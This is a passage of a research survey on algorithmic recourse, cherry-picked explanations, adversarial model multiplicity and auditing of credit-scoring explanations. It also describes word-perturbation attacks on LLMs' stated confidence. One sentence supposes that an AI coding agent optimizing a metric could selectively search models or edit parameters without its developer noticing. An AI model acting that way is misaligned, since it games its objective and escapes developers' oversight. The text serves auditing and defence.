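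Asking for a larger change does not reliably solve the problem. Distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets. A neural network's boundary between approvals and refusals bends, so a case far past one part of it may be close to another, whereas moving further past a straight boundary always adds safety. The stable search therefore starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a case where the approval probability is high and changes slowly. The search more than doubled the average distance on the first two datasets and multiplied it by seven on HELOC.

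How well a promise holds also depends on how the model is updated. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of update, including new seeds, resampled data and different network designs. Small random changes to a network's weights altered 0.95% of its predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from APΔS, a method designed to withstand small weight changes, still worked after such changes, but only 11% still worked after retraining from a new seed. A provider could truthfully advertise the 94% figure and still mislead people whose cases are decided by a retrained model.

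On HELOC, the methods compared as follows, averaged over all eight kinds of update:

| Method | What a counterfactual must pass | Survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Approval by the current model | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| APΔS | Approval after small weight changes | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | Agreement among 32 retrained models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX | Steady approval of similar cases | 100.0% | 0.959 |
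| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher threshold | 100.0% | 1.367 |

BetaRCE accepts a counterfactual only if its sample of 32 models gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of all such models would approve. In practice, all 32 must approve. If they do, and the calculation starts with no assumption about the true approval rate, the lower limit for that rate is about 91%. A single refusal reduces it to 86%.

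A more reliable promise does not always require larger changes from the applicant. On HELOC, APΔS required smaller changes than Wachter's method, and its counterfactuals survived far more often. On the breast cancer data, however, only 58.5% of them survived across all the updates, so a lender would need to test the method on its own data and kind of update. An auditor could recognise an excessive margin by comparing versions of a method. The strict version of RobX required changes 43% larger than the other version did, with no measured gain in survival.

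### Who pays for a safer promise

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, object that these methods place the burden of the provider's freedom to change its model on the recipient. They treat recourse as an implicit contract: someone who makes the recommended change should get the favourable decision. Robust methods keep this contract by recommending changes that move people into regions of the data where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones, and these regions usually reflect majority behaviour. In experiments on 38 datasets, settings where more recourse remained valid after a model update also tended to have larger gaps between groups in the effort recourse required.

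Their alternative is for the provider to train several models of similar accuracy and deploy the one that keeps the most promises. If a randomly chosen model would approve a returning applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent models would do so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.5 and k = 10, this is 99.9%. But the formula covers one applicant, and the provider has to use a single model for everyone, which may approve one returning applicant and refuse another. When Ganesh and colleagues chose the best of 10 or 100 models for a whole population, survival improved most where it had been moderate and hardly at all where it had been close to zero. A dishonest provider could instead choose the model under which the fewest promises hold, and no one could tell this from the model's accuracy.

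### Promises that age

A promise can fail even if the lender doesn't change its model. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and simulated populations whose circumstances followed a trend. Recommendations became less reliable as the trend grew stronger, including those from methods built to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant. In the lender example, if the applicant's income falls by €500 before a €2,000 raise, the score is 59 even though the applicant has done what the letter asked.

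If the letter instead states the full target, an income of €29,000 with a permanent contract and everything else unchanged, anyone who meets it will be approved as long as the model stays the same. This makes the promise clearer but not easier to meet. De Toni and colleagues propose computing recourse for the date when the person will have completed the change. This held up better in their simulations, but it requires forecasting how people's circumstances will develop.

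Advice can also defeat itself when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter whose model favours programmers who are often active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the recruiter tells rejected applicants to be more active there, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity will then be a poor sign of skill, and the next model may ignore it. Advice to complete a relevant degree would stay valid longer, because the degree makes people better programmers. In simulations, advice aimed only at causes of being qualified stayed valid across a wide range of conditions, while standard counterfactuals often did not.

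A promise is less reliable when the applicant's record has gaps, because the provider has to estimate the missing values. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that with one value missing, median recourse validity was 0.713 for ordinary methods and 0.856 for robust ones. With three missing, it was 0.589 and 0.703. A lender that has estimated part of the record should make a weaker promise or ask for the missing information first.

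### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can overstate certainty through its style alone. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied how far people trust wrong answers when a language model argues for them. The 205 participants, recruited at a US university and through Amazon's crowdwork platform, each saw 40 exam-style questions with an answer and a short explanation, both attributed to an AI. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong.

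The explanations varied in four ways:

| Dimension | Variants | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | Counterfactual, influential features, analogy, step by step, stated uncertainty, reframing | Bare rationale |
| Evidence type | Citations and statistics, equations and proofs | General patterns in the data |
| Communication style | Flattering, empathetic | Neutral |
| Presentation format | Visual emphasis, such as tables or bold type | Plain text |

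Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation. Among these ratings, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a drop of just over 1%. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust dropped from 5.76 for right answers to 4.47 for wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues' statement that trust was nearly identical for right and wrong answers applies only to people who said they had relied on the explanation. In their regression across all tasks, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers (roughly 4.75 against 4.38), so trust in wrong answers was about 92% as high. The survey measured how much people trusted the explanation but not whether they would have acted on the answer, so it cannot show how many applicants would accept a wrong refusal.

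The effect depended heavily on the subject:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Participants trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in medicine and business, and also on hard questions, where the difference was 0.20 points. On easy questions, trust fell from 4.98 to 3.69 when the answer was wrong. Someone refused credit is probably more like a participant facing a hard question, because an outsider has little basis for judging a scoring model.

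Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted right answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones. The gap was 0.19 for people with some college education, between 0.5 and 0.6 for those with degrees, and 1.07 for people over 65, though only five participants were that old. Fan and colleagues also count people with strong initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because their trust in wrong answers was still high at 4.61. But their trust in right answers was 5.78, so by the study's own measure, the difference between the two conditions, this group noticed errors better than most.

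The two most persuasive combinations both presented citations or statistics in a neutral tone. With the top one, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. With up to 126 combinations, each received an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers and 16 of right ones, so chance must have influenced the exact ranking. The general pattern is more believable, because citations raised trust in nearly every subject, and flattery and empathy usually did worse than neutrality. A refusal letter that cites statistics in a bank's usual dry tone fits this pattern well.

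### Confidence stated in words

When a language model writes the explanation, it may include a statement of its confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how stable such statements are under attack. Their programs made small changes to a question, such as substituting synonyms, adding typos or removing words, and searched for versions that lowered the stated confidence. Other attacks changed the instructions that the model receives with every question.

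The main tests used two older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, on general and medical questions. Random word changes lowered the stated confidence in 42.5% of cases. The average drop was 17.6 points in those cases and 7.6 points across all cases. The changes also altered 42% of the answers that had been right, and in some settings all of them. The same attack affected GPT-4o less, lowering its confidence in 37.9% of cases, by 11.1 points, and changing 13.3% of its right answers.

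These attacks lowered the models' stated confidence rather than inflating it. In most settings, stated confidence was already above 85%, which left little room for it to rise. But confidence that changes this much when someone swaps a few words is a poor measure of certainty, and a provider could also search for wording that raises it. The provider controls the standing instructions, and the random word changes there lowered average confidence by 11.2 points.

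Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the common defences did not help or made matters worse. Asking a model the same question several times and averaging its stated confidence did not protect it either. Under the synonym attack, confidence fell in more cases with averaging than with a single reasoned answer, for both models and on all three datasets. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because an average can register drops too small to change a single confidence score given as a round number.

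### Checking promises and wording

The most direct check on a promise is the flip rate, the share of applications that the updated model approves once the recommended changes are made. An auditor who has the lender's old letters can submit the changed applications to the current system and count the approvals, which requires only black-box access. Suppose the lender told 100 people that their chance of approval was at least 95%, and the system approves 80 of the changed applications. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate lies between about 71% and 87%, so the lender overstated the chance of approval. If the lender had written "guaranteed", a single refusal would show that the promise was false.

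Black and colleagues, Kostrzewa and Zięba, and Ganesh and colleagues all applied versions of this measure to updates they had simulated. An auditor who applies it to real letters should count every letter, including those that were wrong from the start, because a provider could quote a survival rate that leaves those out. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests on wine data, 93.1% of one method's valid counterfactuals survived the updates. But only 72.8% had been valid for the original model, so only 67.8% of requests led to advice that worked both before and after the updates.

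Simulations also support requiring a margin or agreement among retrained models, as long as the provider names the updates it tested. There is less evidence for expiry dates. De Toni and colleagues show why a promise should not be open-ended, but they did not test a time limit. A lender could back an expiry date by agreeing to judge returning applicants under the old model until then. The lender would need an exception for a model that turns out to be faulty or unlawful, and would have to mention it in the letter.

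To counter persuasive wording, Fan and colleagues propose software that looks up every citation and statistic in an explanation and marks those it cannot verify. They also propose fixed templates that limit how freely a language model can phrase its reasons. They did not build or test either proposal. Checking citations would catch invented evidence, but a genuine statistic can accompany a wrong decision. For example, a loan refusal might correctly state that applicants with short credit histories default more often, even though that fact played no part in the decision.

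A lender could use their experiment to test templates before adopting them. Readers would see the same template with right and wrong decisions, and with a good template they would trust the wrong ones clearly less. To test promises, the lender could ask readers how likely they think approval would be after they make the change, then compare their answers with the flip rate. This comparison is only a proposal, but it would catch wording that the other checks miss. If readers of "€2,000 more income would have led to approval" expect a 90% chance of approval and the flip rate is 52%, the sentence misleads them even though it is true.

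## Selecting which alternatives to disclose

A lender can report accurate confidence scores, keep all its promises and still mislead applicants by choosing which true statement to send them. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in which a lender refuses a woman a loan and tells her it would have approved the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. The lender never told her that it would also have approved her first application if she had been male.

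Everything in that letter is true, and the change it described did lead to approval. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned early on that explanations that highlight a few features give decision makers "unchecked power".

### How much a change of method can hide

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much freedom a provider gains just by switching software. They ran ten counterfactual methods on 40 datasets, with two types of model and 200 cases for each.

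In one case from Adult, the 1994 US census data, the model predicted that a 26-year-old widow earned less than $50,000. Nine of the ten methods found a change that would reverse the prediction, and six of them changed her race or sex. One of the six described a never-married man of 39 with a master's degree, whose relationship status was "wife". The other three did not change her race or sex, and two of those changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. A provider that wanted to keep race and sex out of the explanation could disclose one of those three.

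Across all the datasets, an average of 99.6% of features were missing from at least one of the explanations for a case, so a provider could exclude almost any single feature. Between 62% and 63% appeared in at least one explanation, so the provider could also include most of them. The 99.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because two explanations that each name a single, different feature are enough to bring the figure to 100%. It also covers excluding only one feature at a time, while a provider hiding a model's use of sex may have to exclude marital status as well.

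### A definition and five candidates

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking in relation to a procedure, which consists of a set of models F, a set of explanation methods M, and a utility u that scores each explanation. Running every method on every model for an applicant x gives the admissible explanations:

E(x) = {m(f, x) : f ∈ F, m ∈ M}

Here m(f, x) is the explanation that method m produces for model f. The utility ranks these explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. A provider cherry-picks if it reports any explanation other than the top-ranked one. If a method makes random choices, each seed counts as a separate method because it can give a different result.

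This definition applies regardless of motive. A lender that leaves out age because applicants can't change it is also cherry-picking, unless its utility gives weight to what applicants can change.

In the paper's worked example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The procedure yields five valid counterfactuals, which the table ranks in two ways.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by sparsity | Distance | Rank by proximity |
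|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the lender's criterion is sparsity, candidate 1 wins because it changes only income and gender. The next three tie, and the lower number goes first. A lender that wants to keep gender out of the letter has to report candidate 2 or 3, and either choice is cherry-picking. (The paper has the lender report candidate 4, apparently by mistake, since that one changes gender too.)

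Now suppose the lender picks candidate 3 from the list and only then writes down a criterion, which is to report the closest counterfactual. To measure distance, it scales income and age so that the lowest value in the list is 0 and the highest is 1, and it counts a change of gender or job type as 1. Candidate 3 is then √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 from the applicant and candidate 1 is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044, so the candidate the lender had already picked ranks first.

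Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, because the provider withholds part of the real procedure so that its explanation fits the declared procedure. Both criteria are standard, and the lender could defend the switch by pointing out that sparsity produced a three-way tie. The lender can also choose the scale. If it used the ranges among all its customers, say €200,000 for income and 57 years for age, candidate 1 would narrowly come first again.

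### Rerunning a declared procedure

In the best case, an auditor gets the full declared procedure, including the code, data, models, methods, utility, tie-breaking rule and seeds. The auditor can then rerun everything and check whether the reported explanations rank first under the declared utility. Hinns and colleagues tried this on the Adult data with a random forest and ten seeded runs of DiCE, which produced ten candidate explanations per person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or relationship.

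When the provider claimed to report the closest candidate, the auditor needed only ten cases to show that the claim was false, because for some people the set contained a closer candidate than the one reported. When the provider claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the same ten cases but found eight after extending the check to 100.

Distances rarely tie, but counts of changed features often do, and the provider can then pick whichever tied candidate leaves out sex. The auditor in this experiment compared only the number of changes. If the provider had also declared a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the tied candidate with the lowest seed, the auditor could have objected when the provider chose a different one. If eight discrepancies in 100 cases is typical, a random sample of ten cases has a 43% chance of containing none, and the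 auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The provider in these runs did report the explanation that ranked first under the utility it actually used. The auditor caught a false statement about the procedure. Reruns can catch only such false statements, so a provider that openly declares that it never reports changes to sex will pass.

### How random variation hides selection

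Providers often do not give auditors the full procedure. They may keep the model private, leave out the seeds or describe their criterion vaguely, so the auditor has to estimate what is missing by training a stand-in model or trying many seeds. Finding one better explanation is enough to expose cherry-picking, but ruling it out would require checking every admissible explanation, which is impractical when the search has billions of possible seeds.

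An auditor might therefore look for a drop in quality, since a provider that discards some explanations should be left with worse ones. Hinns and colleagues tested this idea with DiCE's random mode, which replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record. If that does not flip the decision, the program tries two features, then three, and reports the first change that works.

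They used 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each seed once with all features open to change and once with the sensitive ones locked, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, locking the sensitive features gave sparser explanations. Locking features can steer a search like this away from pointless changes, and it leaves a smaller space, which is easier to cover in a limited number of tries.

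Changing the search seed shifted the averages more than changing the model seed did, and switching between versions of DiCE shifted them even more. If a provider's explanations change 2.3 features on average and the auditor expected 2.2, the difference could come from hidden features or from chance variation between seeds.

Hiding features can still leave a trace. In the other 75 pairs, the restricted run was no sparser, so someone who compared many runs would notice a difference, but a provider discloses only one. The experiment also measured the quality of the explanations, not their content. Suppose unrestricted searches would change sex, marital status or relationship for 10% of people. The chance that 500 honest explanations mention none of them is 0.9 to the power of 500, practically zero. An auditor who can query the model and run a similar search could estimate the normal rate and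 show that the provider excluded those features. The provider could still reply that it only wanted to suggest changes that people can make.

### When only the letters are available

Recipients who pool their letters, or journalists who collect them, may know nothing about the procedure. Hinns and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the models, methods or utility, nobody can detect cherry-picking from explanations alone. Every conceivable explanation is admissible, because some model and method would produce it. A letter therefore cannot be inconsistent with the procedure, and searching cannot rule out a higher-ranked explanation.

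The definition stops being useful at that point. The admissible set would include the advice to earn one cent more, since it would work under some model, and that advice would rank above almost any honest explanation by distance.

An auditor can test a declared model class against the explanations applicants receive. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear points system based on income and gender, but actually approves women who earn more than €50,000 and men who earn €50,000 or less. A woman with €45,000 learns that she would have been approved with an income above €50,000, and a man with €55,000 learns that he needed to earn less. In a linear system, an extra euro changes everyone's score by the same amount, so it cannot help her and hurt him. The two explanations therefore prove that the lender's description is false.

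Hinns and colleagues state the general result in terms of the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four. If a set of letters implies a more complicated pattern than the declared class allows, no model in that class could have produced them all. For a linear system, the auditor can skip the VC dimension and use standard software to check whether any linear rule fits all the reported cases.

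This test can expose a false claim about the model, but selective letters can still pass it. The lender in the running example uses a points system, so its letters about income fit a linear rule that includes group G. They do not fit a rule without G, because the minimum income is higher for that group. The test also requires a simple model class. Many banks customarily use one, but neither the GDPR nor the EU AI Act requires it.

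### Choosing among equally accurate models

A provider can also choose among models before it produces any explanation. Models with similar accuracy often give different predictions for the same person, so a provider can train many and keep one that suits it.

Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, did this with scores for each feature's importance. For each of 23 datasets, they took the most important feature in an ordinary random forest and looked for a model with similar or better accuracy in which that feature no longer ranked in the top three. A search that optimized accuracy and the desired ranking together succeeded on 15 datasets within an hour, 14 of them within six minutes. In a 12-hour search covering 92 features, they found no suitable model for 20. The method depends on overlap between features. If job type largely predicts income, a model can rely on either,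 but if all features are independent, a model cannot rely less on one without losing accuracy.

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied the decisions themselves. They treat a model f as near-equal to the best one if:

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

L is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). L* is the score of the best model from an ordinary search, and ε is a tolerance such as 1%. Chou and colleagues distinguish hard manipulation, in which the provider edits the parameters of a trained model, from soft manipulation, in which it searches over ordinary design choices and uses the chosen model as trained.

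### Editing the parameters

Hard manipulation is easiest to follow in a model made of decision trees. Each applicant ends up in one leaf of every tree, and the model adds the values of those leaves to get a score. In the following example with two trees, the provider adds 1 to leaf A and subtracts 1 from leaf C.

| Applicant | Leaf in tree 1 | Leaf in tree 2 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A (+1) | D | +1 |
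| Second applicant | A (+1) | C (−1) | 0 |
| Third applicant | B | D | 0 |

This edit changes only the target's score. If a fourth applicant landed in leaves B and C, the edit would also lower that applicant's score by 1, and no other edit could change the target's score alone. Chou and colleagues prove that a provider can freely set any one person's prediction, without affecting those of the others used to score the model, exactly when all their combinations of leaves are linearly independent. This means the model must have roughly at least as many adjustable values as there are people. A similar result holds for neural networks with a large enough last layer.

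They tested this on HELOC, German Credit, Adult and the Florida criminal records. With a tolerance of 1%, they could reverse the decision for everyone in the validation data except one person in Adult. They could push the probability to 0.9 or 0.1 for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult, but for only 30% in German Credit, where each of the 200 people has a larger effect on the average error.

An auditor with black-box access sees consistent answers. The edits may have changed the scores of people outside the data, as with the fourth applicant, but the auditor has no original model to compare against. An auditor with the model file can see more, including the model's size. The Florida model used 24,000 trees with 616,100 leaves to give 2,164 groups of people distinct combinations of leaves. If the provider also has to hand over its training code and data, the auditor can rerun the training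 and get the unedited model.

The same kind of edit could remove a revealing counterfactual. In the running example, the lender refuses an applicant in G with 56 points and would approve an otherwise identical applicant outside G with 64. With a flexible enough model, the lender could lower the second applicant's score to 58. The two cases would then no longer form an incoherent pair, and a change of group would no longer be a valid counterfactual. Chou and colleagues did not test this, but their theorem covers it if the altered case is among those used to evaluate the model.

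### Searching over ordinary design choices

Anyone who builds a model must choose how to handle missing values, which type of model to use, how to tune and calibrate it, and which random seed to use. Chou and colleagues first ran an ordinary search over more than 600 candidates per dataset and used the best as the reference. They then took the manipulator's role and trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, most of them with four calibration options each. The table shows the share of people for whom at least one near-equal model reversed the reference decision.

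| Data | People tested | Tolerance 0.1% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 5% | Tolerance 1%, with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1,899 | 0% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 9.3% |
| Florida records | 563 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 75.8% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 9,761 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 200 | 41.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 35.0% |

The extra checks covered how well the model ranked people, its calibration and, except on HELOC, group differences in the rate of favourable decisions. They helped on every dataset but left the manipulator many options.

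Reversing 48.5% of the decisions in German Credit took more than one model. Each person may need a different model, so the provider has to know whose decision it wants to change. This is realistic in a dispute, because a provider can train new models after a complaint arrives. The numbers for German Credit are also high partly because the dataset is small. With only 200 validation records, a 1% difference in error could easily be chance, so some models within the tolerance may fail a larger test.

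The provider also has a choice in the calibration step. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) compared three calibration methods on nine credit datasets. Calibration often made near-equal models agree more. But in two small datasets whose models were already well calibrated, it increased both the calibration error and the disagreement, which Cavus attributes to having only 200 to 264 records for calibration. Cavus also cites Chou and colleagues' German Credit result as confirmation, but misreads it. In their experiment, removing the calibration check, not adding it, let the manipulator reverse 9.5 percentage points more of the decisions.

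Chou and colleagues also tested Reconcile, an algorithm for settling disagreements between two models. It finds groups of people whose predictions differ by at least 0.05, compares both models with actual outcomes, and corrects the one that is further off. Reconcile typically resolved most disagreements. But when the manipulator chose the rival model separately for each person, 6.5% of people in HELOC and 41.9% in German Credit ended up with the reversed decision, compared with 1.1% and 19.9% for a randomly chosen rival. The difference is partly because random rivals often agreed with the reference from the start.

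A search like this can happen even when the developer is honest. Chou and colleagues point out that an AI coding agent told to improve some metric could search selectively, or even edit parameters, without its developer noticing.

### What each kind of access exposes

Chou and colleagues summarise what an auditor can identify at each level of disclosure by the provider. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

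| The auditor receives | Edited parameters | Search over design choices |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not identified | Not identified |
| Black-box access | Not identified | Not identified |
| Training data and code | Identified | Not identified |
| A pre-registered search plan | Identified | Identified |

An auditor cannot detect a selective search from the training data and code, because both are genuine and rerunning the code on the data produces the same model. They show how the provider trained the model it kept, but not how many others it trained and discarded.

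The table leaves out statistical evidence, which an auditor can collect without a plan. Sharma and colleagues suggest training many plausible models on the provider's data and seeing where the reported explanation falls among their results. For example, changing an applicant's group might flip the decision in 190 of 200 such models but not in the provider's. That would justify asking how the provider chose its model, but it would not prove manipulation, because an honest provider can also end up with an unusual model and the result depends on which models the auditor considers plausible.

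### Setting the rules in advance

Disclosing a seed proves little if the provider chose it. If one run in five produces a convenient explanation, a provider that tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of finding at least one, and can then publish that seed as if it were the only one tried. Hinns and colleagues recommend that policy, not the provider, should determine the seeds, for example through a set declared in advance or a protocol that combines several runs. They also want providers to state computing budgets as a number of search steps, since a time limit can give different results on different machines. An auditor could go further and choose the seed after the provider has committed to its model. Seeds matter much less where an exact search is fast enough to use.

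Hinns and colleagues raise a more basic objection to reruns. Reproducing a declared run shows that the procedure could have produced the explanation, but not that the provider tried nothing else. A later inspection may not reveal the other runs either, because the provider can delete them.

The timing of the declaration therefore matters more than its level of detail. If a lender deposits its criterion with a regulator before an applicant applies, it cannot tailor the criterion to that applicant. But it can still test several criteria on last year's applications and deposit one that selects explanations that rarely mention G across the whole population.

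Pre-registration applies the same principle to the choice of model. Before seeing any results, the provider files a plan for which models it will train and how it will choose among them. Statisticians already do this for drug trials, and Chou and colleagues recommend it for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court, where it adds little work. Sharma and colleagues add that the plan has to cover the whole range of models and settings in the search. It also needs a rule for picking the winner, because a plan only to "compare 600 models" would let the provider pick any of them.

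Lenders update their models too often for a single plan to last, so Chou and colleagues propose that lenders keep dated versions. Anyone reviewing a complaint can then use the model that made the decision. This stops a lender from training a more convenient model after the complaint, but it does not show why the lender chose the original. Similarly, cryptographic proof of training can show that a particular training run produced the model, but not how many other runs there were. Chou and colleagues also suggest public, versioned models such as TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, because these leave fewer settings to adjust, although their own search still covered 16 to 144 TabPFN settings per dataset.

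Providers have little legal reason to adopt any of this. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas such as credit, hiring, insurance and criminal justice. None required pre-registration. All seven legal instruments they list for credit scoring guarantee some documentation. The GDPR, the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and a British data law also provide access to the model and its training data, but only on request or in some cases.

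A sector standard would take the choice of criterion away from the provider. Goethals and colleagues called for such standards in 2023, and wanted the people affected to have a say in which method applies where. In the short term, they proposed a legal requirement for providers to disclose their method and settings. Hinns and colleagues want standards for areas such as banking to cover the utility, the permitted changes, the model class, the explanation method and the form of reporting. Each of these that a standard fixes reduces the number of alternatives a provider can try and discard.

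But if a standard permits only changes that applicants can make, every lender can leave out G and still comply. Sending several varied counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested, would not prevent this, because a lender that picks all of them can leave G out of each. A standard could instead require lenders to state the smallest change the applicant could make to reverse the decision, and whether changing any protected attribute alone would have reversed it. An auditor with black-box access could check the second statement by resubmitting the application with the attribute changed, without knowing which explanations the lender had considered. Like the search for incoherent pairs, this check would miss stand-ins for G such as postcode.

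## Explanations written by language models

A language model may explain a decision it made itself, for example after reading a loan application and recommending refusal. To do this, it has to predict how it would have treated a slightly different application. The model may instead only put into words a result that a separate system reached by applying fixed rules. It can read those rules, but it still has to work out what they imply for the case.

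Most of the failures researchers have measured are errors, not attacks. They still matter for security, because a provider that falsifies a few explanations can blame the language model, and an auditor will have trouble telling the falsified explanations from ordinary mistakes.

### Asking a model for the smallest change

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to make simple predictions and then to name changes that would have reversed them. In one task, the models predicted from age and education whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so they knew each model's answer to every possible case and could look up the nearest case with the opposite answer. They did the same for 1,600 houses and 1,936 heart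 patients.

The researchers tested validity by showing the model the altered case in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer could not influence it. They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. For example, raising someone's age from 30 to 50 without changing their education gives a distance of (20/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.13.

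When the request did not mention the size of the change, 97% of the proposed changes on the income task were valid, but they were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time on all three tasks, but overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest possible distance. When asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, it proposed the biggest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

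When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, validity on the income task fell to 36%. The valid suggestions were now close to the boundary, but most suggestions did not reach it. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% matched a nearest counterfactual, up from 2.9%.

In the lender example, the applicant needs to earn €2,000 more. With one prompt, the model might advise doubling the applicant's income, and with the other, it might advise earning only €1,000 more. An auditor could mistake the inflated advice for an alternative-focused attack and the insufficient advice for a consistency attack. A provider could also deliberately produce either error by editing one line of the prompt.

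Mayne and colleagues ruled out some innocent causes of the invalid suggestions. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of its invalid suggestions stayed invalid under every wording, so an unstable boundary was not the main problem. Reasoning models could also calculate the distances almost perfectly. But in 30 transcripts of its reasoning, one such model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case and wrote as if some other model would decide. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised validity on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

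### Larger models and edited texts

That study found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a strong link between quality and model size. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model labelled a film review as positive or negative, edited the review as little as possible to reverse its own label, and then labelled the edited version. In another task, it judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the edit reversed the label, averaged over three ways of prompting.

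| Task and model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% |

Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. But these results do not show that large models can locate their decision boundaries. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the meaning of a film review, so even a one-word edit can go far past the boundary. Nobody could check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because there is no complete list of possible reviews. On the income task, by contrast, a model had to identify the exact age at which its answer would change. Neither study included a model released in 2026, so current models may do better at both tasks.

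One prompting method told the model to list the words behind its label first and then change only those. The resulting edits usually stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with words that people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this method made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are mixed. The edits reversed the label more often than those from the plain prompt in 11 of 20 settings. For the three largest Qwen models, they reversed it less often on both tasks, by up to 11 points. An auditor who judged those models' explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

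### What self-explanations reveal

Readers can learn something about a model even from an explanation that misses the exact boundary. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much. They collected explanations from 18 models on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They paired each case with a similar one that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models tried to predict the explained model's answer to the similar case, once knowing only its answer to the original case and once after also reading its explanation.

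The researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. For the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest on diabetes, at 43%.

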